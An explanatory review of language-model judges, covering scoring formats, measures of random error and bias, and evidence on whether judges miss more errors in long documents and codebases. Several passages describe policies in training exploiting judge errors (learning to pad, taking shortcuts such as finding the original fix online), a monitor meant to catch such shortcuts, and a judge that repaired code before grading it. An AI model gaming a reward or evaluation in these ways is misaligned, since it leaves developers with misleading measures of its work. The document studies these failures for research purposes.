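# Systematic biases of language-model judges on long documents and codebases

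## How language-model judges work and how their errors are measured

A language-model judge is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of language models. It receives a task, one or more attempts, and instructions on what counts as good work. It returns a score, a preference, or a list of requirements met and missed. Developers use judges to rank models on leaderboards, to check whether a new version has become worse at something, and to produce grades for training newer models.

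The main alternative to a language-model judge is to ask people. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 84% of software-engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mostly because of the time, money and specialised knowledge it takes. Older automatic metrics count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference answer, and they work badly when many different answers would be good. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested strong language models as a substitute for human graders. It called this approach LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model), and the name is still used.

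### What a judge receives and returns

He et al. describe a judge as a function with four inputs: the type of evaluation, the criteria, the work itself and, optionally, a reference. The judge returns a result, sometimes with an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

A language-model judge might be given answers to the task "Explain in two sentences why the sky is blue." In pointwise judging, it reads one answer and gives it a score, such as 7 out of 10. In pairwise judging, it reads two answers and returns "A", "B" or "tie". In rubric judging, it scores an answer against a list of criteria, which are often weighted. A rubric for this task might give 5 points for saying that air scatters blue light more than red, 2 for naming Rayleigh scattering and 3 for keeping to two sentences. An answer that meets the first and last criteria scores 8 out of 10, or 0.8.

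Each format has drawbacks. In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of outputs (ten outputs make 45 pairs), while pointwise scores can miss small differences. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge 29 pairs of good answers. The two sides averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when scored separately, yet the same judges regularly picked a winner when they had to compare them. Rubrics have to be written first, now often by a model. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), o3-mini and GPT-4o used reference answers to write a list of 7 to 20 items for each question.

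A reference is a correct answer, an expert text or a source document that the judge can compare the work against. An example from Zheng and colleagues shows why it matters. A customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. GPT-4 got this right when asked directly, but when comparing answers of $115 and $295 as a judge, it produced faulty arithmetic that supported $295 and declared that answer correct. Across ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced that to 6, and including its own separately produced solution in the prompt as a reference reduced it to 3.

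All of these judges are static, meaning they only read what they are given. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) traces the move towards agentic judges, which can take actions such as opening files or running the code before they grade.

### Tokens and the context window

Language models process text in tokens, which are short chunks of characters. A common English word is often a single token, and a rare one splits into several. As a rule of thumb, 100 tokens hold about 75 English words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once. The judge's instructions, the work being judged, any reference and the judge's reasoning must all fit inside it.

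Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) counted tokens in several collections of model output in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. The chat answers in MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues built, average 194 tokens. Research reports that Chen and colleagues collected from four models average about 10,100 tokens, roughly fifty times as many, and a set of scientific surveys averages about 28,800. Codebases have no typical size, but at roughly ten tokens per line, 100,000 lines of code contain about a million tokens, around a hundred times as many as a research report.

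The standard GPT-4 of 2023 accepted 8,192 tokens, too few for one of those reports. GPT-4.1, from 2025, accepts about a million, enough for dozens of reports but not for a million-token codebase plus instructions. When the material exceeds the context window, a judge has to work from excerpts, a summary, or its own search through the files.

### Random error and bias

Judges make two kinds of error. Random error varies from one judgment to the next with no consistent direction, while bias shifts judgments in the same direction every time. If a judge adds half a point to every long answer, the average over ten thousand long answers is also half a point too high.

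In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) measured random error by having GPT-4.1 compare two models' fixed answers to 500 coding and maths prompts, then repeating the run with nothing changed. The temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, was set to zero, yet 21.2% of the outcomes (win, tie or loss) differed between runs. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100 because the changes mostly cancelled out. Of the 105 outcomes that differed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. Most of the instability was in close calls. Where another run had the two answers exactly level, 43.4% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% where the judge had a strong preference.

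Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, put the distinction into a formula. Suppose a model attempts n tasks, m times each, and K judges drawn from a pool of P score every attempt. The variance of the average score is then

σ²(task)/n + σ²(attempt)/(nm) + σ²(residual)/(nmK) + [σ²(judge)/K] × (P − K)/(P − 1)

The first three terms shrink as tasks are added. The last one, which comes from some judges being harsher than others, contains neither n nor m, so only more judges can reduce it. With 80 MT-Bench questions, one attempt each and a single judge from a pool of five, the task term for Claude Sonnet 4.6's score is 0.393/80, or about 0.005, while the judge term is 0.427. Zhu and colleagues measure each judge's bias as its distance from the pool's average, so a bias that all five judges share does not show up.

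Similarly, *MÖVE* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark for the German public sector, scores for the same output varied two to four times as much across three judges as across ten reruns of one judge.

Asking one judge many times therefore has limited value, because voting makes a verdict more stable without making it correct. In Yagubyan's data, a majority of 11 votes matched the majority of 50 votes with 95% probability on average. Yet after 50 votes per question, GPT-4o-mini's majority still went to the first-placed answer on 21 of the 29 questions. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that repeated votes share most of their errors. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky answer pairs averaging 106 tokens per answer, Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

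*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) distinguishes a judge that is equally accurate on both systems being compared from one whose accuracy differs between them. The second does more damage. Suppose a judge passes 90% of sound outputs and 20% of faulty ones. Model A does sound work 50% of the time and model B 60%. The judge passes 55% of A's outputs and 62% of B's, which understates the gap but gets the order right. Now suppose B is no better than A but writes longer outputs, and the judge passes 40% of long faulty outputs. B's pass rate becomes 65%, ten points higher than A's, only because its outputs are longer. Testing on more tasks would make that false result look more certain. Expert labels on outputs from both models could expose the error.

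### The measures

The simplest measure of a judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match those of experts. Interpreting that share requires two other numbers, the score from random guessing and the rate at which experts agree with each other. Guessing scores 50% with two options, or 33% if ties count as a third. A judge that matches one expert 80% of the time is doing well if a second expert would match the first only 81% of the time.

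Recall is the share of the actual faults that a judge reports. Researchers often plant errors themselves so that they know the total. A judge that reports 12 of 20 planted errors has a recall of 60%. Recall alone is easy to inflate, because a judge that objected to every sentence would score 100%.

Measuring a judge's errors therefore also requires counting false positives, a term with two meanings in this literature. It can mean faulty work passed by a judge that is grading, or sound work flagged by a judge that is looking for faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses the first meaning. It counts how often a judge credited a rubric criterion that a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected by majority. On medical answers, these wrong credits made up 4.4% of all criteria for GPT-5, 10.3% for GPT-4o-mini and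 37.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly refused credit on only 1.0%, which makes it extremely lenient. Because the judges were compared with a panel of models, these figures miss any leniency that the panel shares with them.

To measure order bias, the tendency to favour an output for its place in the prompt, researchers run each pairwise comparison twice, swapping the outputs the second time, and count how often the two verdicts contradict each other. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calls this the conflict rate and its complement position consistency. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the conflict rate over 1,120 answer pairs was 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Random guessing would give 50%, or 67% with ties as a third equally likely verdict, so the Llama model did worse than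 chance, and an answer's position was largely deciding its verdicts. Yang and colleagues found 32.0% for Qwen3-1.7B and 11.7% to 14.7% for the newer MiniMax M2 models on LLMBar. Some of these contradictions are probably random error, since many of Yorke's outcomes changed without a swap. To isolate order bias, researchers also have to check whether the contradictory verdicts favour one position.

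When a judge ranks several outputs, researchers compare its ranking with the experts' using a rank correlation, most often Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If experts rank three reports A, B, C and the judge ranks them A, C, B, the judge orders two of the three pairs correctly (A above B and A above C) and one incorrectly (B and C), so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. A variant, tau-b, allows for ties.

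### What the 2023 study found

Zheng and colleagues used several of these measures, and their results became the reference point for most later work. Six models answered the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench, and 58 human graders, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched the human votes 85% of the time, while the humans matched each other 81% of the time.

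The 85% figure excludes ties and cases where GPT-4 gave inconsistent verdicts after the answers were swapped. With those cases included and counted as ties, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other (63%). Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two models being compared, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

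The same paper named three biases. To test for length preference, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each with a reworded copy of the list, adding no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. To test for order bias, they had the models compare pairs of near-identical answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%, and most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer. This test was hard because even people could not tell some of the pairs apart. The third bias was self-preference. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and the data were too limited to establish whether the models have this bias.

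All three judges have long been obsolete, and the answers they evaluated were a few hundred tokens each, as in most later judge benchmarks.

### How grades become training signal

Developers can also use a judge's grades to train a model, which is called the policy during training. There are two common ways to do this.

In rejection sampling, developers generate several answers to each question, have the judge score them, and train the policy to imitate the best. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, scored each answer against a weighted rubric, kept the highest-scoring answer if it met a threshold, and dropped the question if no answer did. This gave them 30,000 training examples.

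In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own answers, the judge's score serves as a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle repeats with the updated policy. Li and colleagues calculate the reward by dividing the weight of the criteria met by the total weight, so the answer in the blue-sky example would earn 0.8. Mahmoud and colleagues also allow negative criteria, such as "recommends an unsafe dose", which earn their weight when the answer avoids them. GRPO, a common training algorithm, scores a group of answers to the same question and rewards each by comparing it with the rest of the group.

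The choice of judge during training affects how well the resulting model performs. When Li and colleagues changed only the judge, the model trained with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as judge scored 60.3 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and the model trained with gpt-oss-120B as judge scored 66.2.

Training also changes the effect of a judge's errors. A judge that overrates padded answers misplaces a few models on a leaderboard, but in training it rewards the policy for padding, and the policy learns to pad. Exploitation is a rise in the judge's score that comes from the judge's errors rather than from better work. Both methods encourage it because they select for whatever the judge scores highly.

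## Three views on whether longer work makes judges less trustworthy

Most of the judge errors described so far occurred on answers of a few hundred tokens. Developers now want to train agents (language models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps) on work that would take a person days or weeks. The agent in *KLong* (2026), for example, reads a research paper, writes code to reproduce it and runs the experiments. Its training reward comes from gpt-oss-120b, which grades the result against rubrics.

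There are three broad views on whether language-model judges' grades become less trustworthy as the work gets longer. The first is that length itself makes them less trustworthy. The second attributes the problem to things that often come with length, such as a vague standard of quality. The third attributes it to how developers set judges up. These views are reconstructed from papers on related problems, and the researchers do not form camps. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, supports two of the views.

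### Longer work gives a judge more to miss

Suppose that 2% of the thousand-token stretches in a piece of work contain a fault, that faults occur independently, and that the judge catches 80% of them at any length. Then 0.4% of stretches contain a fault that the judge misses. A 10,000-token report has about a 4% chance of containing at least one missed fault, and a million-token codebase has about a 98% chance. A verdict that no other faults remain in the codebase would therefore almost certainly be wrong, even though the judge catches the same share of faults there as in the report.

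There are also reasons to expect the 80% to fall. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) cites earlier findings that models become less accurate as their inputs grow and as the relevant evidence moves towards the middle of the input. Some faults are contradictions between distant passages, and the number of pairs of passages to check grows faster than the text. A report with 5 sections has 10 pairs that could contradict each other, while one with 40 has 780.

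The Qwen team gives a reason why training would make this worse. They argue that for coding agents, checking a solution is now harder than producing one, because models easily produce complicated candidate solutions that nobody can check reliably. People in computing have long assumed the opposite, as with a sudoku, which is easier to check than to solve. Tests, rubrics and reward models only approximate what the user wants, and users often cannot say what they want until they see a result that lacks it. Training then widens the gap between the approximation and what the user wants, because the model being trained can exploit any one kind of output that the judge overrates, and the judge would have to be right about everything the model might produce to prevent this.

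The team wants a reward that is practical to use at scale, reflects what the user wants, and withstands a policy learning to exploit it. Each common method has about two of these three properties. Software tests are practical at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but cover only a small part of what users care about. Expert review reflects what users want and is hard to exploit, but is far too slow. Language-model judges are practical at scale and can assess much more than tests can, but a policy can learn to exploit them.

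The paper concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". A fixed judge can fail because the policy exploits it or because its scores stop being informative. A judge tuned on weak models may give every output from a strong one the same high score, which gives an algorithm such as GRPO nothing to learn from. The paper argues that verification must change along with the model it checks. Developers would update the judge when the policy outgrows it, train the policy until the new judge stops helping, and then update the judge again.

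This thesis is strictly about how capable the policy is, but the length of its work matters because long tasks tend to be the least specified. A request for a whole software project describes what the program should do but leaves most of the implementation open, so tests written in advance cannot cover every way of getting it wrong. Developers therefore have to rely more on judges just as the work becomes harder to check. The team also cites Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can answer a non-trivial question about program behaviour correctly for every possible program. The theorem adds little here because a judge only has to handle the programs that a policy actually writes.

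Several essays make related arguments about long tasks. In *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (Interconnects, mid-2025), Nathan Lambert considered lengthening training attempts from 10,000–100,000 tokens to 1 million–100 million, where the reward might arrive only at the end. He wrote that "as rewards become sparser, the potential for overoptimization seems even stronger", because training can change many more intermediate steps in ways that are hard to detect. *Evals in the Age of Jarvis*, a forum essay, says that rewards for long tasks are often hard to define and that there is "no single cheap proxy" for success. Rayan Garg's *Rethinking Environments for Long-Horizon Work* (2026) says that long tasks are useful in training only if, among other conditions, their outcomes can be verified.

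The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, raised a different problem. An agent might have to work for two hours "before we can even see if it did it right", which should slow progress. His argument concerns the time each reward takes, so it would hold even with a perfect judge. Sean Goedecke, answering a question from Patel on his own blog, doubted that any general theory of this kind predicts much, because bugs and clever ideas affect training so strongly. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) disputes the related belief that rewards given only at the end of a task soon stop helping small open models. It attributes part of the problem to developers sampling too few attempts at hard tasks, so that every attempt fails and the model gets no signal. Neither Goedecke nor the paper deals with a judge that gives the wrong reward.

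Developers may also avoid the problem by not training on whole long tasks. Lambert suspected that OpenAI had trained Deep Research, its report-writing agent, on shorter component tasks and got it to do longer ones by prompting the model and letting it run. A judge would then only need to grade the components, but training would not correct faults that appear when the agent puts them together.

If a judge's errors do grow, developers may not notice. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, notes that the tools for training and testing these agents share assumptions about what counts as progress on unfinished work. A policy that exploited a mistake in those assumptions would appear to improve in both training and testing. A check like the one in *KLong* could miss this. *KLong* compared its judge's ranking of three models with the ranking from o3-mini, the benchmark's original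 judge. The rankings matched, but they would also have matched if both judges shared a weakness.

### Length is not itself the cause

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of long outputs to test judges, and found that accuracy generally fell with length on three of their six datasets but showed no steady fall on the other three. They argue that difficulty also depends on how explicit, structured and objective the grading standard is. A judge that has the correct answer can grade a very long mathematical argument by checking its last line, but there may be no agreed basis for choosing between two one-page stories.

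On this account, studies that compare short answers with long reports change several things at once. The reports are longer, but they also take more specialist knowledge to judge, have vaguer criteria and leave more room for experts to disagree. Any of these differences could explain a drop in the judges' accuracy.

Research on self-preference has faced a similar problem. Suppose a judge gets a maths question wrong and then has to choose between its own answer and a correct one. If it chooses its own, it looks biased, but it may be unable to tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the two explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picks that answer just as often, the cause is poor judgment on a hard question rather than a preference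 for its own work. This correction removed most, but not all, of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

The reasoning of Roytburg and colleagues also applies to length, which they did not study. A judge that cannot tell which of two reports is better may pick whichever came first or looks more thorough. If long reports are harder to assess, these biases will appear to grow with length even though the judge's uncertainty is causing them. A fair test would hold difficulty constant, for instance by planting the same error in a short document and in a longer version of it.

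Someone who blames length could reply that the distinction makes little practical difference, since work that takes weeks will nearly always be long, vague and specialised. Some of the difficulty also exists only because the work is long. Chen and colleagues list consistency between sections among the special demands of long documents, and a one-paragraph answer has no sections to compare. The distinction does affect the remedy, though, because developers can split the work and judge the pieces separately if length is the cause, but every piece will still be hard to judge if the standard is vague.

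### A better-built judge can keep up

The remaining view is that judges fail on long work because developers hand them a pile of text and ask for a verdict. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives a small example. A user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer. A judge that was given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

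A more capable judge would not necessarily have done better, because the reply alone contained no sign of the error. Information theory states the limit as the data-processing inequality. If a verdict V depends only on the judge's input X, and T is the truth about the work, then

I(T; V) ≤ I(T; X)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. However good the judge's reasoning is, its verdict cannot reveal more about the work than its input does. A judge can partly get round this with knowledge from its own training, but that knowledge is unreliable and will rarely cover a company's private codebase. Kumar and colleagues found that what they showed a judge mattered more than which of three judges they used. Their tests involved tasks such as short questions and news summaries, however, and most of the numerical predictions they drew from their wider theory failed.

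The question put to the judge also matters. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) reports that models that overlook a useful action while carrying out a task can recognise its value as judges, when they see the whole run and are asked whether each action helped. The runs were at most 30 actions long, so this is only weak evidence about judging weeks of work.

Agentic judges go further because they can collect information the developer did not supply. The Qwen team's general thesis supports the pessimistic view, but its work on web pages supports this one just as directly. A static judge that reads a page's source code can mistake more code for better code, and a policy can exploit this by writing more. The Qwen team built a judge that clicks through the page in a browser and grades mainly what happens, so extra code that changes nothing on the page adds little or nothing to the score.

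Other designs try to spare the judge from reading everything. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, one component searches the agent's record and the final state of its work through small, limited queries, and another checks each claim against its source before the claim can count towards the verdict. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives the judge a workspace, tools for finding evidence and a collection of reusable checking methods. The judge looks for evidence where several attempts at a task disagree, and it also challenges claims on which they all agree. After failures, the judge can add new checking methods without retraining the underlying model, so it can more easily improve alongside the policy.

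The Qwen team describes a working version of this kind of updating for coding tasks graded by tests. A monitor checks each run for known shortcuts, such as finding the original fix online, and reduces the reward when it finds one. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent examines a sample of runs, focusing on those that passed the tests or set off the monitor. Before training continues, developers add any new recurring shortcuts to the monitor's list. People who think judges can keep up see this as a way to do it. A pessimist would point out that the reviewing agent is also a language model, and that a shortcut it fails to recognise stays off the list.

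Giving judges tools also creates new ways for them to fail. The Qwen team's judge for whole codebases sometimes repaired the code before grading it. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested eleven judge models on long recordings of computer use and found that they still had trouble with subtle failures and that tools did not consistently help. An agentic judge that investigates weeks of work also has a long task itself, so it can lose track of evidence just as the agent it is judging can.

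### The questions that divide these views

1. Do judges miss a larger share of errors as the text gets longer? If the share stays the same, longer work still contains more missed errors, but developers could reduce the number by checking more than once or in smaller pieces. A rising share on texts of equal difficulty would be strong evidence that length itself is to blame.

2. Do length preference, order bias and self-preference grow with length? The argument that a judge has more to miss does not imply that they do. A judge could overlook half the faults in two codebases and still have no tendency to favour the longer one, the first one or its own.

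3. Does training enlarge these errors? A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs cannot settle this, because a policy in training moves towards the outputs that the judge overrates. Researchers need to compare the judge's scores with an independent measure of quality as training proceeds.

4. Can better-built judges offset the errors, and for how long? A new design may beat a static judge today and still fail once a policy has trained against it. It also has to be cheap enough to run on every attempt, and developers need some way of noticing when it has stopped working.

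## Whether judges miss more errors as the text gets longer

A judge that catches a constant share of errors should find long texts easier to reject, because they contain more errors. Suppose a text contains 10 errors and a judge catches each one with probability 0.3, so it reports 3 on average. If a text ten times as long contains 100 errors and the probability stays at 0.3, the judge reports 30 on average, enough to show that the text is bad. But if the probability falls to 0.03, the judge again reports 3 on average, and the longer text looks no worse than the short one.

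A falling detection rate also makes comparisons less reliable, because the judge has fewer errors to count. Suppose a judge with no preference for either of two long texts compares them by counting the errors it finds, and catches or misses each error independently. One text has 50 errors and the other has 100. At a detection rate of 0.3, the judge finds about 15 and 30 errors, and it finds fewer in the better text more than 99% of the time. At 0.03, it finds about 1.5 and 3 on average. It then finds fewer errors in the better text only about 68% of the time and fewer in the worse text about 17% of the time, and the rest are ties.

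The share of errors that a judge reports could fall as the text gets longer for several reasons. The judge may fail to find the faulty passage. It may read the passage without recognising the fault, for example because it does not know the law that a contract misquotes. Or it may stop after listing a few faults, even though it would have recognised others if asked about them. These causes call for different remedies, and a drop in reported errors does not show which of them is responsible.

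### The same translations at three lengths

The most direct evidence comes from machine translation. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, gave judges translations in which human annotators had already marked the errors. Each judge read the source and the translation, then listed each faulty stretch of text with its type, severity and a short explanation. The translation's score was the sum of these errors, weighted by severity. The judges were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all from 2024. The translations were from English into German and Spanish, and from Japanese into Chinese.

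The judges saw the same translations as segments of one or a few sentences (averaging 103 tokens, counting source and translation together), as whole documents (507 tokens), and as random groups of five documents (2,713 tokens). The total number of errors was the same each time, so a judge unaffected by length would have marked the same total. All three judges marked fewer errors as the text got longer.

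Domhan and Zhu also checked how often the judges ranked two translation systems in the same order as the human annotators did. This accuracy fell with length for Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o, but they report no such fall for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge can evidently mark fewer errors and still rank systems well. This would happen if it missed a similar share of every system's errors but still caught enough to tell the systems apart.

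In this experiment, length alone reduced the number of errors marked, at least for these judges. The long version was not otherwise harder to judge. Its sentences were no more difficult than those in the short version, and the five documents in each group were unrelated, so grouping them created no new contradictions to look for.

The judges seem to have stopped listing errors early. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error lists averaged about 300 tokens when it judged whole documents, but the combined lists came to about 1,000 tokens when it judged the same documents segment by segment. Domhan and Zhu point out that 99% of the replies in a large collection of ordinary chats were shorter than 516 tokens, so a complete list of a document's errors is longer than almost anything a chat model normally writes.

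The standard prompt contained three short worked examples. Replacing them with five examples as long as the text being judged barely raised the number of errors marked in long texts, and ranking accuracy still fell. Asking for an overall quality score as well did not help.

Judges did much better when each prompt asked about a single sentence, while still including the whole source and translation. The number of marked errors then stayed fairly steady across the three lengths, especially for GPT-4o. On long texts, the marked passages also overlapped more with those marked by human annotators, so the additional marks were not just false positives.

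The prompts in this method contained as much text as before, so if long inputs had made the judges unable to recognise errors, asking about one sentence should not have fixed the problem. The judges recognised many of the errors once a prompt directed them to the right place, so they had either not searched thoroughly or stopped too soon. Their short lists suggest that they stopped too soon, but if they were only imitating short answers, the longer examples should have helped more than they did. Both causes probably contributed.

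Fine-tuning was the other remedy that worked. Domhan and Zhu trained GPT-4o on 43,307 annotated examples of all three lengths from the previous year's translation competition. Its error counts became steadier and its ranking accuracy stayed high on long texts, including for two language pairs not in the training data. The trained model ranked systems well even though it marked fewer errors on segments and single documents than the other methods did, so a consistent error count seems to matter more for ranking than a high one.

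With sentence-by-sentence judging, the amount of text the judge processes grows with the square of the document's length, because a document twice as long needs twice as many prompts, each containing twice as much text. Storing the part that all the prompts share reduces the computation but does not eliminate it. The method also suits translation unusually well, because most translation errors lie within one sentence. Domhan and Zhu did not test how well it finds inconsistencies between distant parts of a document, and their longest texts were only about a quarter as long as the average research report in Chen and colleagues' collection.

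### When the model can find the evidence

A judge has to find the relevant passage and then reason about it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether length harms that reasoning even when the model has no trouble finding what it needs. They split simple sums, school maths problems, multiple-choice questions and short programming tasks into the evidence and the question. Then they inserted irrelevant essays between the two, making inputs of up to 30,000 tokens.

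In a separate test, the model had to recite the evidence and the question, and only an exact match counted as a success. With the input extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, as well as it did with the short versions. Yet its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%, so it used the information less well even though it could still access it.

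The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. When accuracy still fell, they masked the inserted tokens so that the model could not take any information from them. The only remaining difference from the short version was that the evidence was further from the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy on the maths problems fell from 86.1% to 66.5%, and that of Mistral-7B, another small open model, fell from 64.5% to 49.4%. In another version, the researchers put the blank space first and kept the evidence next to the question. Accuracy still fell by as much as 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

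A judge might therefore find a faulty passage, quote it correctly and still fail to recognise the fault because of how much text surrounds it. But the effect was much smaller and less regular in larger models. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o still got every sum right, lost 1 percentage point on the multiple-choice questions and lost 7 on the maths problems. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the maths problems. The results for Claude are hard to interpret because the paper gives identical figures for two different tasks. Du and colleagues ran the recitation test only on Llama and Mistral, partly because the larger models sometimes refused to recite long inputs. The experiment therefore does not rule out that GPT-4o and Gemini failed to find the relevant text, as it does for Llama and Mistral.

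The researchers also tried having the model recite the relevant evidence and then solve the problem in a new prompt that contained only the recitation. This raised Mistral's accuracy on the maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7% when the original input included 26,250 tokens of essays. It also improved GPT-4o's accuracy by up to 4 points on a benchmark of questions about long collections of documents.

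None of these tasks involved judging. The question specified what the model had to work out, and all the evidence was in one place. A judge looking for faults does not know in advance which sentence is wrong, and it may need to compare that sentence with two others many pages away. Du and colleagues identify a way length can weaken a judge's reasoning, but we cannot estimate from their results how many more faults it would miss.

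### Where the error lies in the text

*Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 study, is the best-known evidence that models do worst with information in the middle of a long input. However, it tested models that developers have since replaced, and it had them answer questions rather than grade. To find out whether an error's position affects judges, researchers need to vary position separately from the length of the text. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a judge missed an error because the document was long or because the error was in the middle.

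Huang, He and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Long-form RewardBench*. Gemini 2.5 answered each of 100 requests at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers made two versions of each response, inserting a false or harmful statement in one and a similar but correct or harmless statement at the same point in the other. They spread the insertions evenly through the text, one for every thousand tokens, which gave 7,200 pairs. The judge had to prefer the version with the correct or harmless statement.

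GPT-4o was fairly accurate on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy generally fell as responses got longer. It did worst on errors in the middle and better on those near the beginning or end. If a judge's weak area were always everything except the first and last thousand tokens, it would cover a third of a 3,000-token text and 96% of a 50,000-token one, so a larger share of the longer text's errors would fall within it.

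The other judge, Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, is a classifier, which gives a numerical score without writing out an assessment. Its accuracy depended much less on length. It was best at detecting errors near the end, perhaps because the pairs of answers used to train such models begin with the same request and differ only later. A judge's weaknesses therefore depend partly on its design and training. Huang and colleagues also trained their own judges on pairs of different lengths. Judges that wrote out their verdicts tended to become more accurate when trained on longer texts, while classifiers changed little. Together with Domhan and Zhu's fine-tuning result, this suggests that some of the loss of accuracy on long texts comes from training on too few long examples.

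A search found no experiments that separate an error's depth in the text from the text's length in judges released in 2026. It is therefore unclear whether current judges still do worst on errors in the middle of a text, or how quickly their accuracy falls beyond 8,000 tokens.

### Errors planted in reports and papers

Studies of much longer documents control fewer of the factors that affect detection. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted errors in 973 mostly Chinese financial documents and added a harder set of 24 documents of 32,000 to 120,000 words. They tested models from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B. As documents grew from 2,500 to 50,200 words, F1 fell from 40.2% to 16.7%. In English, 50,200 words would usually be about 67,000 tokens, but the ratio differs for Chinese.

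F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the judge's reported errors that are real:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The fall in F1 does not necessarily mean that judges miss more errors in long documents, because F1 can fall sharply even when recall does not change. The main set averaged 4.2 errors per document and the much longer documents in the hard set averaged 3.5, so the longer documents contained far more sound text for each error. If a judge always catches two of four errors, its recall is 50% at any document length. If it also wrongly flags one sound passage every 5,000 words, it makes half a wrong flag on average in a 2,500-word document, which gives a precision of 80% and an F1 of 62%. In a 50,000-word document it makes ten wrong flags on average, so its precision drops to 17% and its F1 to 25%.

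GPT-4o's results on the main set show that flagging sound text can be a bigger problem than missing errors. It caught 78.8% of the simplest errors, such as impossible dates, compared with 60.6% for the human baseline. But only 39.2% of its reports of such errors were correct, compared with 83.3% for the humans. The length result from He and colleagues is therefore good evidence that error reports become less useful on long documents, but much weaker evidence that judges miss a larger share of the errors.

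*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on subtler faults in papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference, which commonly run to tens of thousands of tokens with their appendices. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each identified a paper's main claims and then changed the text so that one of them no longer held. A fresh session of the same model then looked for the error, and the researchers discarded every error it found. After this and other filters, only 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's remained. The benchmark has 713 altered papers, each with one planted error. People checked a sample of 118 errors and judged 110 to be valid.

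Each judge could return up to ten suspect passages per paper, with the most serious first. The table gives the share of papers in which the planted error was among the first three passages, the share in which it was anywhere in the list, and the typical length of the list.

| Judge | Found in first three | Found in up to ten | Median passages listed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
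| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4 to 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

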